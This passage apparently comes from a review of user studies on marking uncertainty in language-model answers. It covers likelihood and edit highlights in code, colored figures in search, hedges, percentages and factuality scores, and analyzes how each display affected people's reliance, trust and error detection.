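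Each programmer worked once with plain code, once with marks on tokens with a likelihood below 0.694, and once with marks on likely edits. To find the likely edits, the researchers first asked nine other programmers to correct the same code, six per task. The researchers then marked whatever at least four of the six had changed. Across the three tasks, the two methods marked 205 and 203 characters.

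The edit marks and the likelihood marks fell in different places. In a task to convert a number to base 7, the code's main mistake was an extra "0" at the end of every result. The edit marks covered only that "0", while the likelihood marks covered correct words such as "if", "else" and "return". In another task, the likelihood marks missed a wrong function name and the lowercase "true" and "false", which Python doesn't accept, but in the third task they caught one of the two errors.

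| | Plain code | Improbable code marked | Likely edits marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Automatic tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Marked pieces left unchanged | – | 73.9% | 35.3% |
| Same pieces left unchanged in plain code | – | 76.8% | 53.5% |

Programmers were significantly faster with edit marks than with likelihood marks (p = 0.003), but the difference between edit marks and plain code was not quite significant (p = 0.066). The number of tests passed did not differ significantly. The time limit probably hid part of any effect, because programmers ran out of time in 70% of tasks with plain code or likelihood marks and in 44% of tasks with edit marks.

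The last two rows of the table compare the same pieces of code with and without marks. Likelihood marks made programmers only three percentage points more likely to change a piece, while edit marks made them 18 points more likely. Edit marks do not seem to have prompted needless changes elsewhere. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that programmers left about 87% of the remaining code unchanged whether or not they saw edit marks.

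The edit marks were a best case because they came from people who had already corrected the same code. A commercial tool would have to predict edits in code nobody has seen before. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest training a model to do this on companies' records of how programmers change suggested code.

Neither kind of mark can flag missing code. In the base 7 task, deleting the extra "0" was enough to pass all the tests, but the code still failed in one unusual case. Three of the nine programmers with edit marks submitted this incomplete correction, compared with three of ten with likelihood marks and two of eleven with plain code. Those with edit marks submitted it soonest, after 6.8 minutes on average, compared with 9.1 with likelihood marks and 7.5 with plain code, but each average covers only two or three people.

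Several participants also assumed that unmarked code was correct. The same assumption might help explain why word shading in Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment made people agree more with the model.

In interviews, the researchers showed participants alternative designs. Almost all disliked seeing exact probabilities when they hovered over a mark, because they didn't know what the numbers meant in practice and had no time to study them. They also disliked a single score for all the code, because it would not help them find the mistake. Some preferred several strengths of shading, so they could look at the most doubtful parts first.

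These results may not carry over to answers in ordinary prose. Programmers can run the code to see whether a change works, while someone reading about a museum may have no quick way to check a date. A model trained on people's edits also learns only from the mistakes they notice. If readers believe a false date, they leave it alone, and the model would learn not to mark it. Readers also change some words as a matter of taste, so the model might learn to mark words like "huge" after all.

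### Marking the figures in a product search

In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) marked only numbers. Participants imagined running an urban delivery service and had to choose between two SUVs. The better vehicle was the one with more cargo space relative to its length.

In a first experiment, which did not mark uncertain words, 90 people made five such choices. Some used an ordinary search engine and the others used a search tool built on GPT-3.5. The GPT-3.5 tool cut the average time per choice from 3.4 to 1.6 minutes. On the first four choices, people were right 92% of the time with the search engine and 95% with the language model. For the fifth, the researchers picked a vehicle whose cargo space GPT-3.5 often got wrong, because it confused the space with the rear seats up and the space with them folded down. On that choice,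 93% of people were right with the search engine and 47% with the language model.

Of the 51 people who used the language model, 27 got wrong information on the fifth choice, and all 27 chose the wrong vehicle. The other 24 got correct information and chose the right vehicle. Nobody searched again after seeing a wrong response, so users were as accurate as the model.

The second experiment tested whether colors would make people check the model's answers. It had 120 participants and three choices, and it used an older model, GPT-3, because OpenAI did not provide token likelihoods for GPT-3.5. One group saw plain text. Another saw figures in red if their token likelihood was 50% or less and in green if it was higher. A third group saw only the red marks. For a figure such as 47.2, the program used only the probability of "47". For figures below 1, it used the probability of the digits after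 the decimal point.

The token likelihoods were real, but the researchers controlled when the model was likely to make mistakes. They put the true measurements of both vehicles into the model's prompt for every query except the first one on the third choice. The model mostly repeated the measurements with high probability when they were in the prompt, and often gave wrong ones with low probability when they weren't. Anyone who searched again on the third choice got a response based on the true measurements.

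Accuracy on the first two choices, where the model was right, was high and similar in all three groups. On the third, where the model tended to be wrong, accuracy was 26% with plain text, 58% with red and green marks (p < 0.01) and 53% with red marks only (p = 0.02).

This pattern of accuracy could mean that people got better at telling right figures from wrong ones, but a display that made them check everything would have produced the same pattern. People who needlessly doubted a right figure could search again, see the same figure and still choose correctly, losing only time.

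Follow-up searches are more informative. Spatharioti and colleagues counted meaningful follow-up queries among people whose first query asked for the complete comparison. With marks, 5 of 24 people (21%) followed up on the second choice and 15 of 31 (48%) on the third. With plain text, at most 2 of 19 followed up on either. The marks mostly prompted checking where it was needed, although about half of the people who saw them on the third choice still didn't check.

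The benefit could easily be smaller in ordinary use. The experiment had one error-prone choice, which always came last, and the researchers prompted the model in a way that made low token likelihoods coincide with wrong figures much more closely than they usually would. Querying a normal language model a second time may also return the same mistake. People who saw the marks were more likely to complain that the tool gave no sources, which suggests they wanted another way to check.

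### Marking words in advice that readers can't look up

Bo and colleagues asked people to judge marked text and told them not to use other sources. They recruited 400 participants and kept 397 after attention checks. Each answered two logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools, and estimated the number of chickpeas and jellybeans in photographs of two jars. Participants first answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again.

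Each participant saw one of four versions of the advice, assigned at random, with about 100 people in each group. One group saw plain text. Another saw the red and pink marks described above, which the researchers had extended to whole words and removed from articles such as "the". A third saw plain text followed by a reminder to verify the information. The fourth saw an argument that implied the answer without stating it.

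People in the marked group knew that red meant "uncertain" and pink "slightly uncertain", but not that the colors came from token likelihoods.

The table shows how often people switched to the model's answer on the LSAT questions after first giving a different answer. The d′ and criterion values are calculated from these pooled rates and do not appear in the paper.

| Version of the advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Difference | d′ | Criterion |
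|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 66% | 56% | 10 points | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| Uncertain words marked | 52% | 38% | 14 points | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 27 points | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Answer only implied | 58% | 37% | 21 points | 0.53 | 0.06 |

The marks reduced overreliance by 18 points (p = 0.01), but people also followed correct advice 14 points less often (p = 0.1). The criterion changed much more than d′, so people mainly became less willing to follow any advice. Bo and colleagues similarly conclude that the interventions in general reduced overreliance partly because they reduced overall reliance on the model.

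The experiment can't rule out a moderate benefit or harm. Each group disagreed with the advice about 170 times on the LSAT questions. The gap between right and wrong advice changed by only 4 points, and the standard error of that change would be about 11 points if the judgments were independent.

Right and wrong advice may both contain many words marked in red, because fluent text has many places where several words would fit. A reader who treats red as a warning will then doubt both. Bo and colleagues don't report how much red each kind of advice contained, so it's unclear whether the marks carried little information or readers failed to use it.

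The researchers manipulated the model's recommendation so that each question had both right and wrong advice, which may have made the marks less informative. If they told the model which option to defend, its token likelihoods would reflect uncertainty about how to phrase the argument rather than about which option was right.

The same reminder to verify appeared under every piece of advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. Even so, only the version with the reminder significantly improved the ratio of right to wrong advice followed (p = 0.04). The reminder may have made people think harder, but they spent about as long on the advice as people who saw plain text.

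The evidence for the reminder is also weak. The paper gives p-values of 0.5 where two rates are equal, which suggests that its tests were one-sided. A two-sided test of the reminder's effect would give a p-value of roughly 0.08. The result comes from only two questions and did not appear again with the jars.

For the jars, the researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

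Someone who first guesses 300, sees advice of 500 and changes to 400 has a weight of 0.5. Advice counted as good if following it would bring the person closer to the true number. People moved at least slightly towards good advice about as often with marks (93%) as with plain text (91%), but the marks reduced full or almost full adoption of it from 47% to 30% (p = 0.02). Full adoption of bad advice fell from 32% to 23% (p = 0.05). The marks therefore made people more likely to compromise between their own estimate and the model's, and the gap in full adoption between good and bad advice shrank from 15 points to 7.

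None of the versions significantly changed the accuracy of people's final answers. Across all groups, accuracy on the LSAT questions rose from 36% before the advice to 46% after it. If people had always chosen the right answer when either they or the model had it, accuracy would have reached 62%, so a useful mark could have raised it further.

Participants also rated their confidence before and after the advice. On the LSAT questions, their confidence rose more when they had followed wrong advice or ignored right advice than when they had made the correct choice (p = 0.02 across all groups). Within the separate groups, this difference was significant only for people who saw marks (p = 0.03). The marks didn't make people less sure of their mistakes, but they may not have caused the difference, because the researchers don't report testing whether it was larger than with plain text.

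People who saw the marks also spent longer on the advice, relative to the time they spent on their first answer, than people who saw plain text. They rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful, and felt that it did less to make them confident. Their decisions show little sign that they had learned which advice to doubt, which would have made the lower ratings reasonable.

### Why the experiments reached different results

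| | Vasconcelos and colleagues | Spatharioti and colleagues | Bo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the marks predicted | Improbable code or likely edits | Improbable figures, which were mostly wrong | Improbable wording |
| How people could check | Run the code and the tests | Search again, with true figures in the model's prompt | Reason it through themselves |
| Measure of discrimination | Changes to marked and unmarked code, but not acceptance of right and wrong code | Accuracy and follow-up searches on easy and error-prone choices | Acceptance of right and wrong advice |

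Being able to check answers did not by itself make likelihood marks useful. The programmers could run their code, but the marks were often on parts that were already correct. In Spatharioti and colleagues' study, participants could check easily and the marks were on the figures that determined the answer, and they found more errors. Bo and colleagues' participants saw marks on ordinary wording, had no outside way to check, and mostly became more cautious.

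The experiments also differ in their tasks, models and participants, so this comparison can't show how much each factor contributed. Bo and colleagues measured discrimination most directly, but they tested the marks under the least favorable conditions. The large accuracy gain in Spatharioti and colleagues' experiment depended partly on the true measurements that the researchers supplied. Developers who want marks to follow factual errors more closely can instead color phrases by an estimate of whether each claim is true.

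## Experiments that show agreement among samples or factuality scores for claims

Marking words by their likelihood often flags harmless ones, so some researchers mark whole claims instead. These marks show how many repeated answers from the same model support a claim, or how well the claim matches a trusted document.

### Showing how many samples support a claim

*RELIC* (Cheng, Sachan and colleagues, 2023) describes an interface that shows sampling agreement for each claim in a long answer. In the paper's example, a user asks about Don Featherstone, who created the pink plastic flamingo lawn ornament. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, writes a short biography and then several more versions of it. The program splits the first version into claims, such as his year of birth, and a second model judges whether each of the other versions supports each claim, contradicts it or does neither.

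A small bar above each keyword shows blue for samples that support it, orange for samples that give a different answer, and empty space for samples that don't mention it. A separate list gives the number of supporting, contradicting and neutral samples for each claim. Clicking a keyword opens the alternative answers, and from there the reader can go to the sentences that contain them.

The alternatives show what the other samples contain, which a count does not. Two participants changed Featherstone's birthplace from "Leominster, Massachusetts" to "Massachusetts" because every alternative was a city in the same state. A percentage beside "Leominster" would not have led them to this edit. But a count can cover many more samples than people are willing to read. When Cheng and colleagues watched five people compare answers without the interface, nobody generated more than five answers per question.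 One of the five said that even with ten samples, they would pick three at random to inspect.

Ten other people then used the interface to check and correct the Featherstone biography while thinking aloud. All ten considered the number of supporting samples the most important cue, but they interpreted it differently. Some wanted to remove any claim that most samples left out, while another accepted minor details if no sample contradicted them. One participant kept the phrase "after much trial and error", which no other sample supported, because it made sense to him.

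The study can't show whether the interface helped people find mistakes, because it had no comparison group, everyone checked the same biography, and the researchers report ratings and comments but not how many errors people found. One participant was pleased at "seeing all orange bars turn into blue" after editing the text. That could be a problem, because editing until every bar is blue makes the biography match what the model usually writes, including its usual mistakes.

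### Showing two or three answers side by side

Lee, Son and colleagues (2024), in *One vs. Many*, showed people whole answers with no agreement score. Their 252 participants read one, two or three passages about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Only about 20% of people in a pilot study knew or guessed the answer. The researchers took a correct passage (United Kingdom) and a wrong one (Germany) from ChatGPT, edited them to have matching details, and paraphrased each. They showed each possible combination, from all correct to all wrong, to a different group.

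Participants then answered three comprehension questions and rated the AI's ability. Those whose passages contradicted each other rated the AI as less capable but scored higher on comprehension than those whose passages agreed. Both effects were stronger with two passages than with three.

Participants could score higher on comprehension without being better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The first question asked for the main answer, and the second for a detail that changed with it. But the third asked for a detail that was the same in all passages, so participants could get it right by reading carefully, without knowing which country to believe. The experiment also used a single topic, so the results may depend on how plausible Germany seemed.

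A contradiction between passages is of limited use to a reader who can't check the answer. Suppose each passage independently has a 70% chance of naming the right country and otherwise names the same wrong one. Two passages will agree 58% of the time, and they will be right in 84% of those cases. When they disagree, the reader knows one is wrong but not which. A third passage creates a majority, but in a two-to-one split the majority is right only 70% of the time, the same as a single passage. Real models also repeat some of their mistakes, which makes agreement less informative than in this example.

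None of the experiments described here or in earlier sections compares plain text with a display of semantic entropy or an agreement percentage in a controlled trial. The evidence that showing sampling agreement would help readers is therefore indirect. Computed agreement often separates right answers from wrong ones, and people who tried Cheng and colleagues' interface found it useful, but neither result shows that readers would make better decisions.

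### Colours and numbers on phrases and words

A factuality score measures how well part of an answer agrees with a source document assumed to be correct. *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) tested ways of displaying these scores in two experiments, each with 104 IBM employees.

In the first experiment, the question was which films Beyoncé had starred in and with whom. Participants saw an answer next to a condensed Wikipedia text. The researchers had written the answer themselves and made about half of it wrong. For example, it called *Austin Powers in Goldmember*, a comedy, a documentary film. Participants first rated the plain answer and then saw it with the scores in three styles:

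- a background colour on every part of the answer, from red (0) to green (1);
- a background colour only on parts with a score below 0.5;
- coloured underlines with the score as a number from 0 to 1.

Each style had a phrase-level and a word-level version. In the phrase-level version, a single mistake lowered the score of the whole phrase, while in the word-level version only the wrong word or short expression, such as "documentary film", got a low score.

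*Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (Do, Dugan and colleagues, 2024) appears to describe the same experiment, so it doesn't add independent evidence about the scores. It also covers displays that link the answer to the source with reference numbers or highlighted passages, which also raised trust ratings.

All of these scores depended on the researchers knowing where the mistakes were. In the first experiment, they assigned the scores by hand after comparing the answer with the source. In the second, they took a language model's correct answers to a medical question and a human-resources question and edited mistakes into them. Software then scored each phrase or word by how similar its meaning was to the original. A real system couldn't calculate these scores this way, because it would need the correct answer first.

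The table shows average ratings on seven-point scales. An asterisk marks a significant difference from plain text.

| Display | Trust, first experiment | Trust, second experiment | Ease of checking, first experiment | Ease of checking, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 2.63 | 2.75 | 4.29 | 4.81 |
| All phrases coloured | 3.31* | 3.67* | 4.74* | 5.03 |
| Low-scoring phrases coloured | 3.22* | 3.38* | 4.53 | 4.58 |
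| Numbers on phrases | 3.21* | 3.55* | 4.38 | 4.51 |
| All words coloured | 3.62* | 3.34* | 4.72* | 4.23* |
| Low-scoring words coloured | 3.49* | 3.18* | 4.88* | 4.44 |
| Numbers on words | 3.54* | 2.94 | 4.32 | 3.57* |

Participants in the second experiment ranked all seven versions from 1 (best) to 7 (worst). Colour on all phrases had the best average rank, 2.56, compared with 3.56 for numbers on phrases. Plain text and numbers on words came last, at 5.14 and 5.16.

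The evidence that any display makes checking easier is weak. Participants rated checking as easier with colour on all phrases in the first experiment (p = 0.03), but the difference was not significant in the second (p = 0.27). Even in the first experiment, no two versions differed significantly in ease after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Participants also always saw plain text first, so they had already had a chance to check the answer before they rated the other versions.

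Numbers on words made checking feel harder in the second experiment, possibly because its answers had more of them. The answer in the first experiment had 10 scored words or short expressions, compared with 17 in the medical answer and 39 in the human-resources answer. One participant complained that the numbers made the text hard to read. A designer who wants to show numbers would probably do better to attach them to phrases than to words.

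### Why higher trust doesn't show better discrimination

Almost every display raised trust, although the answer contained the same mistakes each time. This could be reasonable, because a system that marks its own mistakes is more useful than one that doesn't, and participants may have had the marks in mind when they rated it. But they may also have believed more of the answer, including the wrong parts. We can't tell from a single trust rating whether they did, because the researchers didn't ask them which statements they believed.

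Readers can become more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, as they did with word shading in Villavicencio and colleagues' medical experiment. These readers might well report higher trust and might also prefer the display. A preference shows what people would like to use, but they may like a display because it is colourful or makes the system look careful.

Do and colleagues offer some evidence that the displays brought trust closer to the level the answer warranted. In the first experiment, when participants saw the scores, trust rose among the 87 who had given the plain answer a low or middling accuracy rating and fell among the 17 who had rated it as accurate. The second experiment showed the same pattern with groups of 91 and 13.

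Part of this pattern would probably appear even if the scores had no effect. Ratings vary somewhat by chance, so people who start with unusually high ratings tend to give lower ones later, and people who start unusually low tend to give higher ones. A comparison group that rated the plain answer several times would show how much of the change comes from this chance variation. The researchers call this part of their analysis exploratory.

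### Highlighting mistakes or hiding them

*Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) did ask people to judge right and wrong statements. Its 148 participants, also IBM employees, each read four ChatGPT biographies of people they were unlikely to know. On average, a biography contained 34 separate claims, 43% of them wrong. The study used right-or-wrong labels that human annotators had given each claim for an earlier research project, instead of computed scores.

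The researchers randomly assigned participants to five groups. One group read the original text. Two groups read it with highlighting, either orange on the wrong parts or blue on the right parts. For the last two groups, the researchers replaced the wrong parts with "[..]" or made them vague, so that "Paris in 1950" might become "another country in the 1950s". After each biography, participants judged whether one statement about the person was correct. They could open a link to the person's Wikipedia page before deciding.

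| Version of the biography | Statements judged correctly | Opened the link | Trust (1–5) | "I understood when the AI might be wrong" (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 78% | 58% | 3.22 | 3.26 |
| Wrong parts highlighted | 66% | 37% | 3.23 | 3.69 |
| Right parts highlighted | 78% | 60% | 3.31 | 3.37 |
| Wrong parts removed | 86% | 59% | 3.87 | 3.12 |
| Wrong parts made vague | 90% | 56% | 3.87 | 2.97 |

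(The wording in the last column is a paraphrase of the survey question.)

People who saw the mistakes highlighted judged fewer statements correctly than people who saw the original text, even though the highlights came from human fact-checkers. The 12-point difference was not statistically significant. A rough 95% interval, calculated from the spread of individual results, runs from 27 points worse to 3 points better, so a large benefit is unlikely.

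People who saw the mistakes highlighted may have been less accurate because they relied on the highlights instead of looking things up. They opened the link for 37% of biographies, compared with 58% in the group that saw the original text, but this difference was not significant either.

The last column shows why researchers shouldn't rely on how well people feel they understand a system. The five groups' order on felt understanding is the reverse of their order on correct judgments, apart from the tie at 78%. People who saw the mistakes highlighted felt most able to tell when the AI might be wrong, but they judged the fewest statements correctly. The differences in felt understanding were not significant, so the reversal may be due to chance, but the groups that judged best clearly didn't give the highest ratings.

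Removing mistakes or making them vague led to significantly more correct judgments than highlighting them, although neither differed significantly from showing the original text. People who read the edited biographies had an easier task, since someone who never reads a false claim is less likely to believe it and can reject it later because nothing in the biography supports it. Their results don't show that they were better at telling true claims from false ones in the text they read.

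Hiding mistakes also requires knowing which statements are wrong. The researchers had the annotators' labels, so they could remove the mistakes and keep almost everything else. A system that relied on typical confidence scores would also remove many true statements, just as the simulated system in the third section withheld many right answers.

The two IBM studies also found different effects on trust. Highlighting the doubtful parts raised trust in Do, Ostrand and colleagues' experiments but made no difference in Do and Geyer's. All participants in the earlier experiments saw the plain answer first and then the marked versions, so they could compare them. Do and Geyer's participants saw only one version, as users of a finished product normally would. Some of the rise in trust may therefore have come from the comparison.

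### Coloured quotes in climate scripts

Marks on claims might work differently for professionals with a deadline. *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied 26 screenwriters, journalists, film-makers and other creative professionals with experience of climate stories. In two 20-minute tasks, the participants developed story ideas with an AI assistant that quoted from 162 research documents. Both versions of the assistant had numbered references, but one also underlined each quote in green, yellow or red, and clicking on the quote opened the document at the right place.

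The colour showed how closely the quote matched the source document, not how likely the claim was to be true. A program looked for the exact words, then for substantially overlapping text, and finally for a few shared keywords. A perfect quotation from an outdated report would therefore be green. One participant complained about outdated sources, and another called some responses about hydrogen misleading and factually incorrect.

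Xu and colleagues checked all 84 quotes with a medium or low score and confirmed problems with 79 of them, so the warnings were usually right. The assistant had invented 37 quotes, attributed 36 to the wrong source and paraphrased 6. The researchers did not check the other 1,256 quotes in the same way, so we don't know how many faulty ones got a green line.

With the underlines, average trust rose from 4.58 to 5.11 on a seven-point scale (p = 0.036). Participants also hovered over references or quotes 21.4 times on average, up from 3.5, which Xu and colleagues interpret as more checking. But 525 of the 555 hovers were on the coloured underlines, which the plain version didn't have, and hovers on the numbered references fell from about 90 to 30 in total. Some hovers on underlines may also have been accidental, since a quote is a much larger target than a reference number.

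Opening a source is better evidence of checking. Participants opened sources 2.6 times on average with the underlines and 1.8 times without, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.26). With the underlines, they made more visits of less than 30 seconds (p = 0.04), which may have been long enough to confirm a quote because the link led straight to it. The colours did seem to direct attention. Among the 18 people who hovered over both low-scoring and high-scoring quotes, each low-scoring quote received 3.2 hovers on average, compared with 0.9 for each high-scoring one.

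The version with underlines also included the direct links and a three-dimensional map of the documents. Few people used the map, but some of the extra visits could be due to the links rather than the colours. Xu and colleagues did not measure whether participants noticed the faulty quotes or kept them out of their stories.

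## How readers interpret a percentage

A reader can use "85%" sensibly only if they take it to mean roughly what the designer intended. The experiments so far mostly measured what people did after seeing a score rather than what they thought it meant. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) studied both, through interviews, a survey and a large experiment. The researchers collected the data between March and June 2025 and published the results in October 2026. Four of the six authors worked at Meta during the research, and the survey included the company's chatbot, Meta AI.

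### What people think "85%" means

The researchers interviewed eight people in the United States, aged 16 to 29, who used AI tools at least weekly. They showed participants mock-ups of a chatbot answering questions about a medicine's side effects, including a version with 85% under one response and 30% under another. All eight wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, and most preferred a percentage to a label such as "high confidence" because it seemed more exact. But participants disagreed about what the percentage measured, and several changed their interpretation during the interview.

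The table applies four of their interpretations to an imaginary answer that makes ten claims and has "85%" below it. The last column gives a reasonable response to each interpretation.

| What "85%" means to the reader | What it implies about the answer | What the reader might do |
|---|---|---|
| The chance that the answer is right | There is a 15% chance that it is wrong | Check it if a mistake would be costly |
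| The share of the answer that is right | One or two of the ten claims are wrong | Look for the wrong claims |
| How closely the answer follows its source | Most claims match the source, which may itself be wrong | Check whether the source is reliable |
| A sign that the system has checked the answer | Someone or something has already looked for mistakes | Skip the check |

The first two interpretations differ more than they seem to. If each of the ten claims has an independent 85% chance of being right, the whole answer has only about a 20% chance of being free of mistakes. A reader who thinks 85% describes the whole answer would then trust it far too much.

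A low score causes similar confusion. If 30% is the chance that a yes/no answer is right, the opposite answer is more likely. If it measures how closely the text follows a source, the answer may still be true. If it means the system has not checked much, the reader has a reason to check the answer but no particular reason to expect a mistake.

The most worrying interpretation is that the system has already checked the answer. One participant said high confidence meant "you double-checked, you verified", so she wouldn't need to. None of the four methods of computing a confidence score involves checking the answer against an outside source, so a reader who believed this would fail to check wrong answers that had high scores. Villavicencio and colleagues saw fewer web searches and link clicks when reasoning steps had scores, which would fit this interpretation, but they didn't test it.

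Some of the other interpretations are correct for certain products. In the climate-story assistant, for example, the colour of each quote showed how closely it matched its source. Someone who had learned to read scores that way would misunderstand a trained confidence score, which estimates the chance that the answer is right.

People who agree on what a percentage means can still disagree about how high it needs to be. One interviewee wanted 100% for a question about his health, while a participant in Kapoor and colleagues' exam experiment was comfortable with anything above 40%.

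Eight interviews can show that these interpretations exist but not how common they are, and older people may interpret the scores in other ways. Warren and colleagues suggest telling users what a score represents and how the system calculated it. That seems sensible, although they didn't test whether an explanation would lead people to check the answers that need checking.

### How often people check answers

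Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 US adults who used an AI chatbot at least once a month. Of these, 947 said they checked answers some of the time, 39 said they never did, and 14 said they always did.

The most common ways of checking were searching online, reading the sources the chatbot gave and looking at what other people had written about the topic. The two least common were asking the chatbot for a confidence rating and comparing several chatbots.

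People may want a confidence rating even if they are reluctant to ask for one. When the researchers asked, 79% said it would be important to know that a chatbot was not confident about health advice, 77% about legal matters and 59% about everyday questions such as recipes. Users may not know that they can ask for a rating, or they may doubt the reply. Such doubt would be reasonable, since some models' self-reported confidence is nearly useless. If a score appears automatically, people don't have to ask for it, but they still have to decide whether to believe it.

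These figures probably overstate how carefully people check. In Kim, Vaughan and colleagues' 2025 experiment on sources, most participants never opened one. The survey also counts someone who checks one answer in fifty as checking some of the time. About 45% of respondents were quite or extremely confident that they could judge the accuracy of a chatbot's answers, although the next experiment suggests that people find this very difficult.

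### One screenshot with an assigned score

The experiment's 5,151 participants were also US adults who used AI at least monthly. Each looked at one screenshot of a chatbot conversation for at least 30 seconds. The question in the conversation was about how to care for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure.

The researchers randomly assigned each person a right or wrong answer. The wrong answers told people to water the plant every day, multiplied force by mass instead of dividing, or gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice daily instead of 100 mg. They also randomly assigned one of six displays:

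- no indicator;
- a label for high or low confidence;
- the same label in a more prominent speech bubble;
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%;
- icons for sources;
- icons for sources, with wording in the answer that expressed high or low confidence.

Participants rated the answer's accuracy from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). They also rated how much they would trust the chatbot's responses. The researchers then revealed whether the answer was right, and participants rated their trust again.

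Among people who saw some form of confidence, answers shown with high confidence got an average accuracy rating of 3.77, and those shown with low confidence got 3.62 (p < 0.001). Right and wrong answers also averaged 3.77 and 3.62, respectively. The confidence display therefore influenced ratings about as much as whether the answer was right.

Both effects were small. If the ratings followed bell curves of equal width, the gap between ratings of right and wrong answers would correspond to an AUC of about 0.55, barely better than guessing. Steyvers and colleagues' first experiment found a higher AUC, 0.59, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Warren and colleagues used only three questions, and each participant rated only one answer, so differences in how generously people use the scale add noise.

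The confidence effect also seems small for scores as different as 85% and 30%. If participants had converted these percentages to positions on the five-point scale, the results would have been 4.4 and 2.2. The actual difference was 0.15. That figure combines all four confidence displays, but the effect of high or low confidence did not differ significantly between them.

The rating scale may be part of the reason. Its middle options, "partially accurate" and "mostly accurate", were about how much of the answer was right. Someone who took 30% to be the chance that the whole answer was right had no obvious way to express that. Participants also had no decision to make and nothing to gain from studying the display. Confidence labels had a much larger effect in Fregosi and colleagues' puzzle experiment, where people had to choose an answer.

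#### Confidence in right and wrong answers

The increase in accuracy ratings from high confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. A difference could have appeared even though the confidence scores were random. For example, participants who knew the physics might have ignored an 85% below the wrong formula but been reassured by the same number below the right one. About 4,100 people saw a confidence display, so the experiment would probably have detected a difference as large as the overall confidence effect, but it could easily have missed a smaller one.

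The researchers assigned high and low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right. The study therefore shows how strongly displayed confidence changes people's beliefs, but not whether scores that tracked accuracy would help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

A rough calculation suggests how much confidence scores might help if people reacted to them in the same way. Suppose that three quarters of right answers and one quarter of wrong answers had a high score. The scores would have an AUC of 0.75, but the gap in people's accuracy ratings would grow only from about 0.15 to 0.23, raising the AUC of those ratings from about 0.55 to 0.57. This calculation applies only to first impressions, because people who used a product for weeks might learn to give its scores more weight.

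#### Lower trust in percentages

Before the researchers revealed the correct answer, people who saw percentages trusted the chatbot least. Their trust was significantly lower than that of people who saw confidence labels (by 0.13 standard deviations, p = 0.033) or source icons (by 0.16 standard deviations, p = 0.045), but not significantly lower than that of people who saw no indicator.

The comparison with source icons is uneven because some people in the percentage group saw 30%, while the icons had no low-confidence version. Percentages and labels both had high and low versions, but "30%" may sound worse than "low confidence". Lower trust may also be appropriate when many answers are wrong, so this result doesn't mean percentages are a worse display.

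Trust depended more on the topic than on whether the answer was right. It was 0.25 standard deviations higher for gardening answers than for medication answers, and 0.08 higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Warren and colleagues suggest that confidence displays were less effective for medical questions, but the effect of high or low confidence on perceived accuracy did not differ significantly between topics.

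#### Trust after a confident error

Participants' trust rose by an average of 0.45 points on the five-point scale when they learned that the answer was right, and fell by 1.42 points when they learned it was wrong. The type of display no longer made a significant difference, which is unsurprising because participants now knew whether the answer was right.

Trust fell more sharply when a wrong answer came with high confidence (p = 0.025 for the interaction between confidence and correctness). In interviews, participants found low confidence in a right answer confusing but acceptable, while one said high confidence in a wrong answer would probably make him stop using AI.

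Trust may fall more sharply after a confident error partly because it starts higher. If high confidence raises trust at first, and trust then drops to the same low level once people learn the answer is wrong, it will have fallen further. A larger fall therefore doesn't prove that people who saw a wrong answer with high confidence ended up trusting the chatbot less than those who saw one with low confidence. Dhuliawala and colleagues' betting experiment provides better evidence of lasting damage, because people continued to bet less long after the confident errors had stopped.

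Warren and colleagues conclude that cautious scores may be preferable. Lowering every score would reduce the number of highly confident errors, but it would also make people trust correct answers less.

### When a model writes "I'm not sure, but"

Words might be easier to interpret than percentages. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested hedges in an experiment with 404 people and eight yes/no medical questions. The answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, an AI search engine, and half were wrong. Participants could open the links in the answers or search the web.

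One group saw the original answers. In two other groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but…"). The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge was equally likely on right and wrong answers. A fourth group worked without the AI.

With first-person hedges, people's final answers matched the AI's 74.8% of the time, down from 80.9%, and their accuracy rose from 63.9% to 72.8%. Both changes were statistically significant. The general hedges had smaller effects that were not significant. People without the AI got 74.2% right, so the first-person hedges restored most of the accuracy that people lost by using an AI that was wrong half the time.

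The next table separates right and wrong AI answers. The acceptance rates are estimates from an exploratory analysis, and the d′ and criterion values are calculated from them.

| Version of the answers | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% | 21.5 points | 0.76 | −0.82 |
| First-person hedges on half | 90.2% | 52.2% | 38.0 points | 1.24 | −0.67 |
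| General hedges on half | 88.7% | 59.9% | 28.8 points | 0.96 | −0.73 |

People who saw first-person hedges accepted fewer wrong answers and no fewer right ones. Greater caution alone would not explain this improvement. The rates in the table imply that these people judged 69% of answers correctly, whereas in the signal detection model, people with the first group's d′ of 0.76 could judge at most 65% correctly, however cautious they were.

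This is puzzling because the hedges were random, so they couldn't show which answers were wrong. Comparing hedged and unhedged answers within the first-person group helps explain the result. People in this group accepted 92.9% of right answers that had no hedge and 89.2% of those that had one. For wrong answers, the figures were 56.4% and 48.0%. Their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d′) was about 1.3 in both cases, so a hedge made people more cautious about that answer but no better at judging it.

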